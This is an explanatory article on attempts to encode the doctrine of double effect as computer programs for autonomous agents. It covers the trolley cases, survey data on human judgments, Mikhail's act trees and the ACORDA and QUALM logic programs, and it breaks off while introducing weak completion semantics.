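# Formalizing the doctrine of double effect for autonomous agents

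## The doctrine, its conditions and the cases used to test it

In moral philosophy, the doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed it, largely for questions about killing, and it is still used in debates about bombing, abortion and the care of the dying.

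Since 2007 several groups of researchers have tried to state the doctrine precisely enough for a computer program to check an act against it. Its form seems suited to programming, because it is a short list of conditions, all of which an act must meet. But the conditions refer to things such as intentions and the worth of lives, which somebody has to supply before any program can run. So for each attempt, one has to ask which parts of the verdict the program derived and which its author wrote in.

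### The four conditions

Accounts of the doctrine usually start with Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologica*. In the article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* Aquinas observed that one act can have two effects, of which the agent intends only one. A man who fights off an attacker might save his own life and also kill the attacker. If he intends only to save his life, the act is lawful, provided he uses no more force than the defence requires. Aquinas added that a private person may not intend to kill, even in self-defence. Soldiers and officers of the law may intend to kill for the public good, but they sin if they act from private hatred.

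Scholars disagree about whether this is the modern doctrine because they disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". If the word covers only a person's final goal, then Aquinas allowed the defender to kill as a means of staying alive, which the modern doctrine forbids. The Jesuit scholar Vicente Alonso defended that reading in 1937. Joseph Mangan argued against it in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), partly because the soldier in the same passage intends to kill for the common good, so "intend" there covers means as well. According to Mangan, sixteenth-century theologians applied the principle to one kind of case at a time, a 1647 treatise made it general, and J. P. Gury's 1850 handbook gave the first modern account.

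Mangan's own wording is now one of the standard ones. A person may do something that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold at once:

1. The act in itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

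The conditions on intention and on means overlap because, as Philippa Foot (1967) explained in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, a person strictly intends both the ends he aims at and the means he takes to reach them. But an agent can violate the condition on intention without violating the condition on means. For example, a pilot bombing a weapons factory may intend to kill the families living beside it because he hates them, even though their deaths do nothing to help destroy the factory.

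The condition on means can also be stated without mentioning the agent's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* in which the good effect must flow from the act at least as immediately as the bad one, "in the order of causality, though not necessarily in the order of time". This version could be checked from a diagram of causes and effects.

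Proportionality keeps the doctrine from excusing every harm that an agent merely foresees. In Foot's example, merchants sell cooking oil that they know to be poisonous. They do not intend the deaths, but they are still murderers, because earning a living does not justify killing anyone. The condition also depends on more than the number of people harmed or helped. Gury required a more serious reason the more probable the harm was and the more closely the act was connected to it. Many writers also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. Michael Walzer, writing on war in 1977, held that soldiers must accept extra risk to spare civilians.

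Versions of the doctrine differ in strictness. The Catholic tradition absolutely bans killing an innocent person as a means. On a secular reading, a harm used as a means may only need more justification than the same harm as a side effect. A programmer would write the Catholic version as a constraint that no benefit can override and the secular one as a heavier weight on harms used as means. Mangan would probably have distrusted both encodings, since he called the principle a guide to prudent judgment and "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula". He also noted that moralists who apply it to identical cases often reach opposite conclusions.

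### The two bombers

The standard illustration of the difference between intended and foreseen harm compares two wartime pilots. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* gives the version that the philosopher Michael Bratman made popular. Both pilots want to help win the war by weakening the enemy. The terror bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children and so terrorize the population. The strategic bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows his bombs will also kill children nearby, but his aim is to destroy the munitions. According to the doctrine, the terror bomber acts wrongly, while the strategic bomber may go ahead if the military gain is great enough.

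*The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* gives a stricter version of the example, in which the bombs hit a munitions depot in both cases and kill the same children in a nearby school. The pilots differ only in why they chose the target. A program would therefore need each pilot's plan to tell them apart, because a complete record of what each pilot did and what followed would not be enough.

Foot described a way to tell whether a death is part of an agent's plan, which is to consider what the agent would do if the victim survived. She compared a judge, who can calm a murderous mob only by having an innocent man executed, with the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer away from five men towards one. If the one man on the track clings to the tunnel wall and survives, the driver will not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs his victim dead, so if the hanging fails he must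 find another way to kill him. By the same reasoning, the terror bomber would have to come back if the children escaped.

Consequentialists reject the distinction because they hold that only consequences, or foreseeable consequences, decide whether an act is permissible. On their view, two raids with the same deaths and the same military gain must be either both permissible or both wrong. Some people who aren't consequentialists also doubt the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites T. M. Scanlon among those who think a bad intention reveals a fault in the agent's reasoning but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Foot herself came to think that the judge and the tram driver differ for another reason, which is that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them.

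### The six trolley cases

Later philosophers call Foot's tram a trolley. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander and added two cases, one with a man on a footbridge and one with a track that loops back. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, was an early attempt to program the doctrine. It used six cases from psychological research that recur in much of the later work.

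In all six cases, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. The five die unless the agent acts, in which case one man dies instead.

| Case | What the agent does | What saves the five | What happens to the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Throws a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track | The trolley leaves their track | The trolley hits him on the side track |
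| Footbridge | Pushes a heavy man off a footbridge | His body stops the trolley | The trolley hits him |
| Loop | Throws a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track leading back to the main one | The body of a heavy man on the side track stops or slows the trolley | The trolley hits him |
| Man-in-front | Throws a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track | A heavy object on the side track slows the trolley | The trolley hits him because he is standing in front of the object |
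| Drop Man | Throws a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge | His body stops the trolley | The trolley hits him |
| Collapse Bridge | Throws a switch that brings a footbridge down onto the track | The fallen bridge stops the trolley | He is standing on the bridge and dies when it falls |

In Footbridge, Loop and Drop Man, the collision with the man saves the five, so on the usual reading the doctrine forbids the act. In Switch, Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge, the five would survive even if he were somewhere else, so his death is a side effect and the doctrine permits the act. In surveys, most people agree with the doctrine on five of the six cases but are closely divided over Loop.

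Comparing only Switch and Footbridge makes a poor experiment because the two cases differ in too many ways. For instance, the agent touches the man on the footbridge but not the man on the side track. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) therefore paired Loop with Man-in-front. In both cases, the agent throws a switch, the trolley takes a side track, and the same numbers of people are at stake. The heavy thing on the track is the man himself in Loop and an object behind him in Man-in-front. Drop Man allows a similar comparison with Footbridge, because the man still falls but the agent does not push him.

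Loop is the troublesome case. Thomson first considered testing whether an agent uses someone by asking whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had gone out of existence just before the agent began. The agent could have done so in Switch but not in Loop, where without the man's body the trolley would run round the loop and reach the five from the other side. Yet Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, and she thought that the agent may turn the trolley in both cases. Frances Kamm's revision, the doctrine of triple effect, also permits the act in Loop. A program that forbids it therefore contradicts the judgment of many philosophers and of 56% of the people whom Hauser and colleagues asked about the case. In Thomson's version the man's body stops the trolley, whereas in the version that Hauser and colleagues used it slows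 the trolley and gives the five time to escape.

The closeness problem makes even the verdict on Footbridge less secure than it looks. The agent needs the man's body to stop the trolley, but strictly speaking he does not need the man to die. If the man got up unhurt, the plan would still have worked. So the agent might say that he intended only the collision and foresaw the death. Foot used a story about cavers to show how absurd this defence can become. They are trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the only exit, so they blow him out with dynamite and explain that they never wanted to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Some effects are clearly too close to what an agent aims at to count as unintended, but Foot asked what the criterion of closeness could be and had no answer. A broad criterion may count too many effects as intended. *Revising the Doctrine of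 Double Effect* (1994) describes someone whose only defence against a deadly attacker is a flame-thrower. If the terror bomber counts as intending to kill civilians when he only needs them to look dead, then the defender may also count as intending to kill when he only needs to stop the attack. The doctrine might then forbid killing in self-defence, which was Aquinas's original example of a permissible killing. Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but none has won general agreement.

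### What a program needs

Before a program can check the four conditions for a particular case, it needs the following:

- A model of actions and effects, which lists what the agent can do and what would follow from each option, including the option of doing nothing.
- A valuation of effects, which marks some as good and others as bad and gives some way of comparing them. The program also needs to know which acts are wrong in themselves.
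- The agent's intentions, or at least a goal and a plan from which the program can work them out.
- A test for means, which separates the effects that help to bring about the goal from those that only accompany it.

A case's encoding is its translation into these facts, rules and values. Researchers have encoded cases in several formal languages, which share a few basic ideas.

A logic program consists of rules with a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. The rule `dies(man) <- divert, on_side_track(man)` means that the man dies if someone diverts the trolley and he is on the side track. Many logic programming languages treat a statement as false unless some rule or fact supports it, so the programmer need not list everything that does not happen. A rule whose conclusion is falsity acts as a prohibition. For example, `falsum <- kills_as_means` rules out every course of action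 in which the agent kills as a means. This rule does not define killing as a means, so the programmer must either write further rules that define it or enter `kills_as_means` as a fact.

Rules of this kind have no built-in notion of time, so fluents are used to add one. A fluent is a statement whose truth can change, such as "the man is alive". This one is true at the start and stays true until an event ends it. If the trolley hits the man at moment 3, the fluent is true through moment 3 and false from moment 4 onwards. The event calculus, a set of logical axioms for this sort of reasoning, requires only a description of which events start and end which fluents.

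Structural equations represent how variables depend on one another and leave out time. For Switch, let *D* be 1 if the agent diverts the trolley, *M* be 1 if the man dies, and *F* be 1 if the five die, with each variable 0 otherwise. The equations are *M* = *D* and *F* = 1 − *D*. Such a model is useful because one can set a variable by hand and recompute the rest. If *D* is set to 1, the man dies and the five live, and setting it to 0 reverses both outcomes.

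That comparison applies the but-for test, which says that X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. The man would have lived without the diversion, so the diversion caused his death. The test fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. If two bystanders each throw a switch, and either switch would have been enough to kill the man, he would have died even if one of them had not acted, so under the test neither bystander killed him.

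One can also use the but-for test to identify means by keeping the act, removing the harm by hand, and checking whether the good effect disappears. In Switch, with *D* at 1, setting *M* to 0 changes nothing for the five, so the death is a side effect. Footbridge has two natural encodings. Let *P* stand for the push and *B* for the man's body being in the trolley's path. If the modeler writes *B* = *P*, *M* = *B* and *F* = 1 − *B*, then setting *M* to 0 leaves the five alive, so the death is again a side effect and the push meets the condition on means. If the modeler leaves out *B* and writes *M* = *P* and *F* = 1 − *M*, then the five die when *M* is set to 0, so the death is a means. Both encodings predict the same deaths for pushing and for not pushing. The closeness problem now arises in the choice of variables, which the modeler makes before the program runs.

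## Human judgments and Mikhail's computational account

Pereira and Saptawijaya chose to program the doctrine of double effect because experiments had found that people of many backgrounds judge trolley cases in line with it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gave the same reason and added that many legal systems rely on the doctrine. They assumed that people will expect autonomous systems to settle moral dilemmas much as humans do and to justify the result.

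In the same experiments, most people could not state the principle they seemed to follow. Programmers therefore had to infer the rule from the pattern of verdicts rather than ask people for it, and more than one rule fits that pattern.

### The web surveys

Hauser and colleagues collected answers from about 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website, the Moral Sense Test, between September 2003 and January 2004. The test had 19 scenarios. Each visitor saw three dilemmas and one control question with an obvious right answer. The published analysis covers only four scenarios, which correspond to Switch, Footbridge, Loop and Man-in-front. The researchers compared only the first scenario each person judged, so that earlier answers could not affect the results.

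| Case | Role of the harm | Share who called the act permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | 89% |
| Footbridge | Means | 11% |
| Man-in-front | Side effect | 72% |
| Loop | Means | 56% |

Hauser and colleagues noted that physical contact could also explain the famous 78-point gap between Switch and Footbridge, as could the fact that the agent in Footbridge creates a new threat while the agent in Switch redirects an existing one. The gap shrinks to 16 points in the more closely matched pair, Loop and Man-in-front. Only 44% of people forbade the act in Loop, so if the people who judged the two cases were alike, at most 44% would have given both of the verdicts that the doctrine requires.

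Even the 16-point gap appeared only when different people judged the two cases. Among those who judged both in one session, 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues suspected that the nearly identical wording led people to repeat their first verdict, so they wrote to people who had seen just one of the cases and had agreed with the doctrine on it. An average of about 20 weeks after the original test, 207 of them judged the other case. A third agreed with the doctrine on both cases, and the rest gave both the same verdict.

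Govindarajulu and Bringsjord summarized the survey as showing that people's choices adhered to the doctrine whatever their background and whatever the order of the dilemmas. This fairly describes Switch and Footbridge, since all 36 subgroups tested, sorted by traits such as age, religion and education, permitted Switch more often than Footbridge. But it is too strong for Loop, which most women (61%) but just under half of men (49%) permitted. And although the visitors came from 120 countries, about 84% of those who judged Switch or Footbridge were American. The survey had too few people from elsewhere to compare countries on Loop and Man-in-front, so it left open whether the distinction between means and side effects holds across cultures once other differences between the dilemmas are removed.

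The researchers also asked people who had permitted Switch and forbidden Footbridge to explain themselves. They accepted any explanation that named a real difference between the cases, even one unrelated to means, but 70% of the usable explanations failed to do so. Some people appealed to a gut feeling. Others counted lives in one case, said that killing is wrong in the other, and did not reconcile the two. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, but 59% of them still failed. For Loop and Man-in-front, only 23 explanations were usable, and three of those succeeded.

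Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this inability more carefully by comparing double effect with two other principles. They used 18 pairs of scenarios, each varying a single factor. Six pairs contrasted harm as a means with harm as a side effect, six acting with failing to act, and six harm by physical contact with harm at a distance. The 332 participants rated each scenario from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), so the results are average ratings rather than the share of people who permitted each act.

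In all six pairs about means, participants rated the harm used as a means as worse, but most of the differences were small. Four were 0.3 points or less on the seven-point scale, and the largest was 1.12. These differences show that people think one act is worse than the other, but not that they would forbid one and allow the other.

The explanations varied much more. Participants gave an adequate reason 81% of the time when the pair contrasted acting with failing to act, 60% when the cases differed in physical contact, and 32% when they differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. In 22% of the explanations for this last kind of pair, people said they were unsure how to justify their ratings. In another 17%, they denied any moral difference between two cases they had rated differently.

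### The effect of physical contact

One group of scenarios in the same study allows a direct comparison of the three factors. In the base case, which is nearly the same as Drop Man, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar to slow it down. Cushman and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the base case | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Pushing the man by hand (rated worse) | 1.07 |
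| Letting him fall by not pulling a lever (rated better) | 0.70 |
| Dropping him as a side effect of diverting the boxcar (rated better) | 0.50 |

Contact therefore mattered about twice as much here as the doctrine's central distinction. The four conditions do not mention contact, so a program that applies only those conditions will treat Drop Man and Footbridge alike, even though people judge pushing to be worse.

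It is not obvious that a programmer should correct for this. Many participants could see that contact had affected their ratings, but some of them then rejected it as a reason. One wrote of having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". A designer should include contact to predict human verdicts, but has some reason to leave it out if the aim is to write rules that people would stand by on reflection.

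### Mikhail's act trees

The legal scholar John Mikhail, one of Hauser's co-authors, tried to work out what the mind computes to reach the verdicts people gave in the surveys. He had presented Switch and Footbridge to 40 people in the late 1990s with Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke. They found the same sharp difference in verdicts and the same puzzlement among participants, one of whom called the reaction intuitive and "not logically justifiable".

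Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, explained this by analogy with language. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. Similarly, he argued, people judge acts permissible or impermissible using a moral grammar to which they have no conscious access. He used the term universal moral grammar for the inborn capacity from which a child would develop a particular moral grammar, similar to the capacity Noam Chomsky proposed for language.

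The trolley stories do not contain words such as "means" or "battery", and they seldom state what the agent intends. So on this account a reader must first turn the story into a structured description, which Mikhail drew as a tree of acts. The analysis runs roughly as follows:

1. Split the story into separate descriptions of what the agent does, and put them in order of time.
2. Connect them by cause. The agent throws a switch, by doing so turns the train, and by turning it causes the train to hit a man.
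3. Mark the descriptions that amount to legal wrongs, here battery (roughly, harmful contact with another person's body) and homicide.
4. Identify the agent's end, which a reader will normally take to be saving the five. The acts that lead to it are means, and whatever branches off is a side effect.
5. Apply the prohibitions to the finished tree.

Mikhail's trees for the two main cases are as follows. Time 0 is when the agent throws the switch in one case and throws the man in the other, and the letters stand for intervals of unspecified length.

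| Part of the tree | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throwing the switch (0); turning the train (*n*) | Touching the man (−*m*); throwing him (0); causing the train to hit him (*n*). Each is also a battery. |
| End | Preventing the train from killing the five (*n*) | Preventing the train from killing the five (*n* + *o*) |
| Side effects | Causing the train to hit the man, which is a battery (*n* + *o*); homicide (*n* + *o* + *p*) | Homicide (*n* + *p*) |

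In Switch, the five are safe as soon as the train turns, and their rescue doesn't depend on the train later hitting the man. In Footbridge, the agent commits three batteries before the rescue in order to bring it about. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, described ordinary morality as combining a ban on purposeful harm with a rule that lets people cause other harm if doing so reduces the harm overall. The ban rules out pushing the man, while the second rule permits turning the train because one person dies instead of five.

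These verdicts depend on the causal links in step 2, not only on the order of events. The battery comes before the rescue in both Loop and Man-in-front, but in Man-in-front it is a side effect.

The trees also contain an answer to the closeness problem. They distinguish the two cases by their batteries, since homicide is a side effect in both. An agent who says that he wanted only the collision, and not the death, has still admitted to a battery as a means. In the earlier equations for Footbridge, the prohibition attaches to *B*, the man's body being in the trolley's path, so it no longer matters whether the modeler makes the rescue depend on *M*, his death. This works only because the law already lists battery as a wrong separate from killing.

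The answer therefore depends on the definition of battery, which Mikhail revised. His early trolley experiments used a legal textbook's short definition, which covered any contact with a person without permission or privilege. He later judged it incomplete because it left out harm and did not make clear that battery requires an act, not an omission. His revised definition, taken from an American summary of tort law, has three elements: an act, an intention to cause a harmful or offensive contact, and a resulting harmful contact. Consent and legal privilege become defences.

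"Intention" in this definition must be broad to fit the trees, since the collision in Switch counts as a battery even though the agent only foresees it. The battery's place in the tree, rather than the definition itself, therefore distinguishes means from side effects. The revision may also remove one of the three batteries in Footbridge, because merely touching the man does not harm him, although the collision with the train does.

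### Rival explanations

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues attributed the same verdicts to emotion because, in a brain-imaging experiment published in 2001, "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones did. Mikhail classified the dilemmas by legal category. Of the 25 personal ones, he classed 22 as purposeful battery or intentional homicide, two as rape or sexual battery, and one as a negligent failure to rescue. The 19 impersonal dilemmas included only one purposeful battery, and the rest covered subjects as varied as tax evasion, insider trading and vaccination policy. In his view, the experiment had compared violent crimes with a mix of unrelated subjects, and people react emotionally to violent crimes because they have already recognized them as violent crimes.

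Loop and Man-in-front give this view some independent support. The agent throws the same kind of switch in both cases, so a theory based only on how personal the act feels predicts no difference in how people judge them, but Hauser and colleagues found a small one. They accepted, however, that emotion might still play a part alongside an analysis of causes and intentions.

The difference also does not show that people have a special faculty for morality. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between means and side effects and between acts and omissions also affect people's nonmoral representations of events. Their evidence suggests that the distinctions influence moral judgment through these more general representations. In *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, Martin rejected the comparison with grammar altogether.

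This dispute bears on the programmers' reason for choosing the doctrine. Cushman (2014) considered it well established that the doctrine describes a consistent feature of human judgment. But he noted that most psychological theories treat this feature as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, which may be a reason to doubt its moral importance. If they are correct, a machine that reproduced the feature might still give verdicts that people accept more easily, but reproducing it would not make those verdicts right.

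### Why the trees were not yet a program

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called Mikhail's 2011 book one of the first careful treatments of the doctrine, but they judged its level of formalization "not amenable to automation". This is partly because Mikhail followed the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished a theory of what a system computes from the representations and procedures it uses to compute it. Mikhail put the theory of what is computed first, but a program cannot run without the procedures.

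The nodes in Mikhail's trees are English phrases, which a person has to interpret. That person must recognize that "throwing man" is a battery, and must place the collision on the path to the rescue because the man's body is what stops the train. The verdict on Footbridge is then easy to read off, but the person has already done most of the moral analysis. To automate that analysis, a programmer would have to write the facts of each case and the rules of cause and effect in a formal language, along with a definition of means that a machine could test.

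Pereira and Saptawijaya set out to reproduce the majority's verdicts on the six trolley cases in a logic program. They summarize each verdict in one word and give Loop's as "impermissible", although a narrow majority in the Harvard survey had judged it permissible.

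## Prospective logic programs, 2007 to 2017

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their trolley programs for ACORDA, a logic programming system that chooses between decisions by working out in advance where each one leads. They call this approach prospective logic programming. ACORDA reaches a decision in four steps:

1. It assumes one of the decisions that the programmer has listed, such as throwing the switch or just watching.
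2. It derives everything that follows from that decision. The decision and its consequences together make up a scenario.
3. It removes any scenario that violates a constraint.
4. It compares the remaining scenarios and keeps the preferred ones.

Logic programmers call the assumed decisions abducibles, after abduction, which means reasoning from an outcome back to a hypothesis that would produce it.

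Pereira and Saptawijaya used a version of the doctrine with only two parts, a ban on harm as an intended means and a requirement that the act lead to a greater good. The constraint in step 3 enforces the ban, and the ranking in step 4 stands in for proportionality. The programs do not check whether an act is wrong in itself. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira later compared the two steps to a psychological theory in which quick emotional reactions produce prohibitions and slower reasoning weighs outcomes.

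### The rules for Switch and Footbridge

In a longer version of the paper from 2009, Pereira and Saptawijaya gave rules for all six trolley cases. These are the main ones for Switch:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `expect(watching)` | The agent can just watch. |
| `train_straight <- consider(watching)` | If he watches, the trolley goes straight on. |
| `end(die(5)) <- train_straight` | If the trolley goes straight on, the outcome is five deaths. |
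| `expect(throwing_switch) <- side_track` | The agent can throw the switch if there is a side track. |
| `turn_side <- consider(throwing_switch)` | If he throws it, the trolley turns. |
| `kill(1) <- human(X), on_side(X), turn_side` | If the trolley turns and a human is on the side track, it kills one person. |
| `end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N)` | If the trolley turns and kills *N* people, the outcome is that the five survive and the agent has killed *N* people unintentionally. |

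The programmer wrote the label `ni_kill`, for non-intentional killing, into the last rule, so every death that results from turning the trolley counts as unintentional. The five deaths that result from watching have no label, because Pereira and Saptawijaya treated watching as an omission.

In Footbridge, the agent can push whatever stands near him:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `expect(shove(X)) <- stand_near(X)` | The agent can push anything that stands near him. |
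| `on_track(X) <- consider(shove(X))` | Whatever he pushes lands on the track. |
| `stop_train(X) <- on_track(X), heavy(X)` | A heavy thing on the track stops the trolley. |
| `kill(1) <- human(X), on_track(X)` | If that thing is a human, one person dies. |
| `end(save_men, i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)` | If a human stops the trolley, the five survive and the agent has killed *N* people intentionally. |
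| `end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) <- inanimate_object(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)` | If an object stops the trolley, any killing is unintentional. |

Two more rules ban intentional killing. The first, `intentional_killing <- end(save_men, i_kill(Y))`, defines an intentional killing as any outcome labeled `i_kill`. The second, `falsum <- intentional_killing`, is a constraint that removes every scenario containing one.

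Suppose a heavy man named John stands near the agent. If ACORDA assumes that the agent pushes him, it derives that John is on the track, that he stops the trolley and that one person dies. The outcome is `end(save_men, i_kill(1))`, which is an intentional killing, so ACORDA discards the scenario. The agent can then only watch, and the five die. Because ACORDA applies the constraint before it counts deaths, it treats the ban on intentional killing as absolute, as the Catholic tradition does, and would forbid pushing John however many people that would save.

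In Switch, neither scenario contains an intentional killing, so ACORDA ranks both. Watching leads to five deaths and throwing the switch to one, so ACORDA discards watching. If the numbers were equal, it would discard throwing the switch instead. The ranking goes beyond the doctrine, which permits throwing the switch but doesn't require it.

In the published runs of Footbridge and Loop, the agent has a harmless alternative, a heavy rock that could stop the trolley instead of the man.

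| Case as programmed | Decisions left after the constraint | Decision left after the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Throw the switch, watch | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge, with both a man and a rock near the agent | Push the rock, watch | Push the rock |
| Loop, with a man on one side track and a rock on another | Turn the trolley towards the rock, watch | Turn the trolley towards the rock |
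| Man-in-front | Throw the switch, watch | Throw the switch |
| Drop Man | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | Throw the switch, watch | Throw the switch |

In one variant of Footbridge, the program leaves open whether a man or a rock stands near the agent, so ACORDA has to consider both situations at once. The usual comparison would then rule out watching even when the man is there, because pushing the rock in the other situation kills nobody. For this variant alone, Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the comparison with a rule that removes any scenario in which five people die while a rock is within reach.

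The 2009 version also encodes the doctrine of triple effect for the Loop trolley case. Later work with another system added probabilities to model how a jury would judge a case in which no one witnessed the push.

### The criticism of the label

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, objected that the programmer tells the program which killings are intentional. They pointed out that nothing in the conditions `human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)` shows that a killing is intentional, so a programmer could label them either way. The program therefore leaves out the most important reasoning, working out what an agent intends.

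They also objected that each new case needs its own program, even when it shares most of its features with an old one, which is redundant and can lead to inconsistencies if the same expression means different things in different programs. Finally, they argued that the programs encode the relationship between an action and its consequences rather than inferring it, so nobody could use them to work out who is responsible for an outcome. They concluded that the approach fell short of the general framework for modelling morality that Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted.

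The criticism of the label applies to Switch. If a programmer turned the side track into a loop, so that only the man's body could save the five, the rule would still produce `ni_kill`, because none of its conditions depends on what saves them.

The other five cases are less arbitrary. They use the same pair of labelling rules as Footbridge, with small changes such as slowing the trolley instead of stopping it. ACORDA works out from the facts what stops the trolley, and the killing counts as intentional if that thing is a human. This is a crude test of whether a person is used as a means, but it gives the expected verdict in all five cases.

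However, the test depends on which facts the programmer includes. In Man-in-front, the program describes the rock as heavy and on the side track, but describes the man only as a human in front of the rock. If the programmer added that the man is also heavy and on the side track, ACORDA would derive an intentional killing and forbid the act, even though the rock would still have saved the five without him.

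Saptawijaya and Pereira later acknowledged that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules for each case.

### Counterfactual queries in QUALM

In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the label with the but-for test for means. They query whether the agent would have missed the goal if the wrong effect had not occurred. If so, the action is impermissible; otherwise, the effect was only a side effect and the action is permissible.

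They implemented this query in a prototype called QUALM. It follows a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl but leaves out his probabilities:

1. **Abduction.** Find assumptions that explain what actually happened, and hold them fixed. Whether a forest would have burned without lightning, for example, depends on whether somebody had also lit a barbecue there.
2. **Action.** Change the program so that the wrong effect does not occur, even though its causes are still present.
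3. **Prediction.** Run the changed program and check whether the agent still reaches the goal.

Their main example is the pair of bombers, although they call the strategic bomber's raid tactical bombing. With the abbreviations written out, the rules are as follows:

| Terror bomber | Strategic bomber |
|---|---|
| `civilian_target_hit <- terror_bombing` | `military_target_hit <- tactical_bombing` |
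| `civilians_killed <- civilian_target_hit` | `civilians_killed <- tactical_bombing` |
| `enemy_terrorized <- civilians_killed` | |
| `war_ends <- enemy_terrorized` | `war_ends <- military_target_hit` |

In the terror bomber case, QUALM starts from the observation that civilians died and the war ended. The only available explanation is that the terror bombing took place, so QUALM adds this to the program as a fact.

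It then changes the rule for the deaths to `civilians_killed <- civilian_target_hit, not make_not(civilians_killed)`. When QUALM adds the fact `make_not(civilians_killed)`, the rule no longer applies, so the bombs still hit the civilian target but nobody dies. Without the deaths, the program cannot derive that the enemy is terrorized, or therefore that the war ends. The deaths were thus a means to ending the war, and the terror bombing is impermissible.

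For the strategic bomber, QUALM blocks the deaths in the same way, but the bombs still hit the military target and the war still ends. The deaths were a side effect, so the bombing is permissible.

The change in step 2 is temporary. QUALM gives it a time just after the original events, for example 1.01 if they happened at time 1, and can cancel it afterwards without rewriting the program. In a shorter 2017 paper, *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya proposed running such queries in reverse, starting from a wrong outcome and searching for a change that would have prevented it.

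### How far the query answers the criticism

QUALM avoids the objection to the label because none of the bombing rules describes a killing as intentional, and the same form of query separates means from side effects in both cases.

It also partly meets the objection that each case needs its own program. The two bombers do have separate programs, but Pereira and Saptawijaya say they separated them only to make the presentation clearer. A better example is Saptawijaya and Pereira's version of Loop on a foggy day, where changing one fact changes the verdict without any change to the rules. Because of the fog, the agent takes the looping side track for a straight one. The program has one rule for each kind of track. On a straight track, turning the trolley is enough to save the five, but on a loop the trolley must also hit someone heavy enough to stop it. While the fact `foggy` holds, the five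 would survive in the program even if the trolley did not hit the man, so turning it is permissible, as in Switch. Once the fog lifts, the same query shows that the collision is a means, so turning the trolley becomes impermissible.

The example also shows a weakness in the program, which represents what the agent believes as if it were true and has no separate way to represent what the track is really like. Its rule `sidetrack(straight) <- foggy` literally means that fog makes the track straight. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord made this criticism more generally, arguing that the logic programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya, and those of Berreby and colleagues, are extensional. Roughly, this means that the programs cannot distinguish between statements that are true in the same circumstances. A person can believe one such statement without believing the other, so extensional systems easily run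 into contradictions when they represent beliefs and intentions.

The programmer still decides what causes what. The verdict on the terror bomber depends on the rule `enemy_terrorized <- civilians_killed`. If the programmer instead wrote `enemy_terrorized <- civilian_target_hit`, assuming that the sight of bombs falling on a city is frightening enough, the war would end even without the deaths. QUALM would then classify the deaths as a side effect and permit the bombing. The programmer also chooses which effect to ask about. In the bombing cases the query removes the deaths, but in Loop it removes the collision, and the program for Loop has no separate statement for the man's death.

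Like any but-for test, the query can give the wrong answer when more than one cause would be enough to produce the outcome. Pereira and Saptawijaya describe two allied countries that carry out a terror bombing together, where the killings by either country would be enough to terrorize the enemy into ending the war. Tested separately, each country's killings would count as a side effect, because the war would have ended without them. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by treating the two countries as a single agent and removing both sets of killings at once. This gives the expected verdict, but someone has to know in advance which harms to group together.

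The query covers only the condition on means. It does not compare civilian deaths with the benefit of ending the war, so it would permit the strategic bombing no matter how many civilians died. ACORDA at least counted deaths. The query would also permit the raid by the pilot who bombs a factory but hopes to kill the families beside it.

### Trolley cases in weak completion semantics

A related encoding from Dresden uses both counterfactuals and hand-written labels. According to TU Dresden's *The Weak Completion Semantics* (2019), the work began after Pereira gave a colleague in Dresden, in 2017, a copy of *Programming Machine Ethics*, his book with Saptawijaya. Weak completion semantics is a theory of human reasoning based on logic programs. It treats a statement as unknown if the program has no rule for it, whereas many logic programming languages treat such a statement as false.

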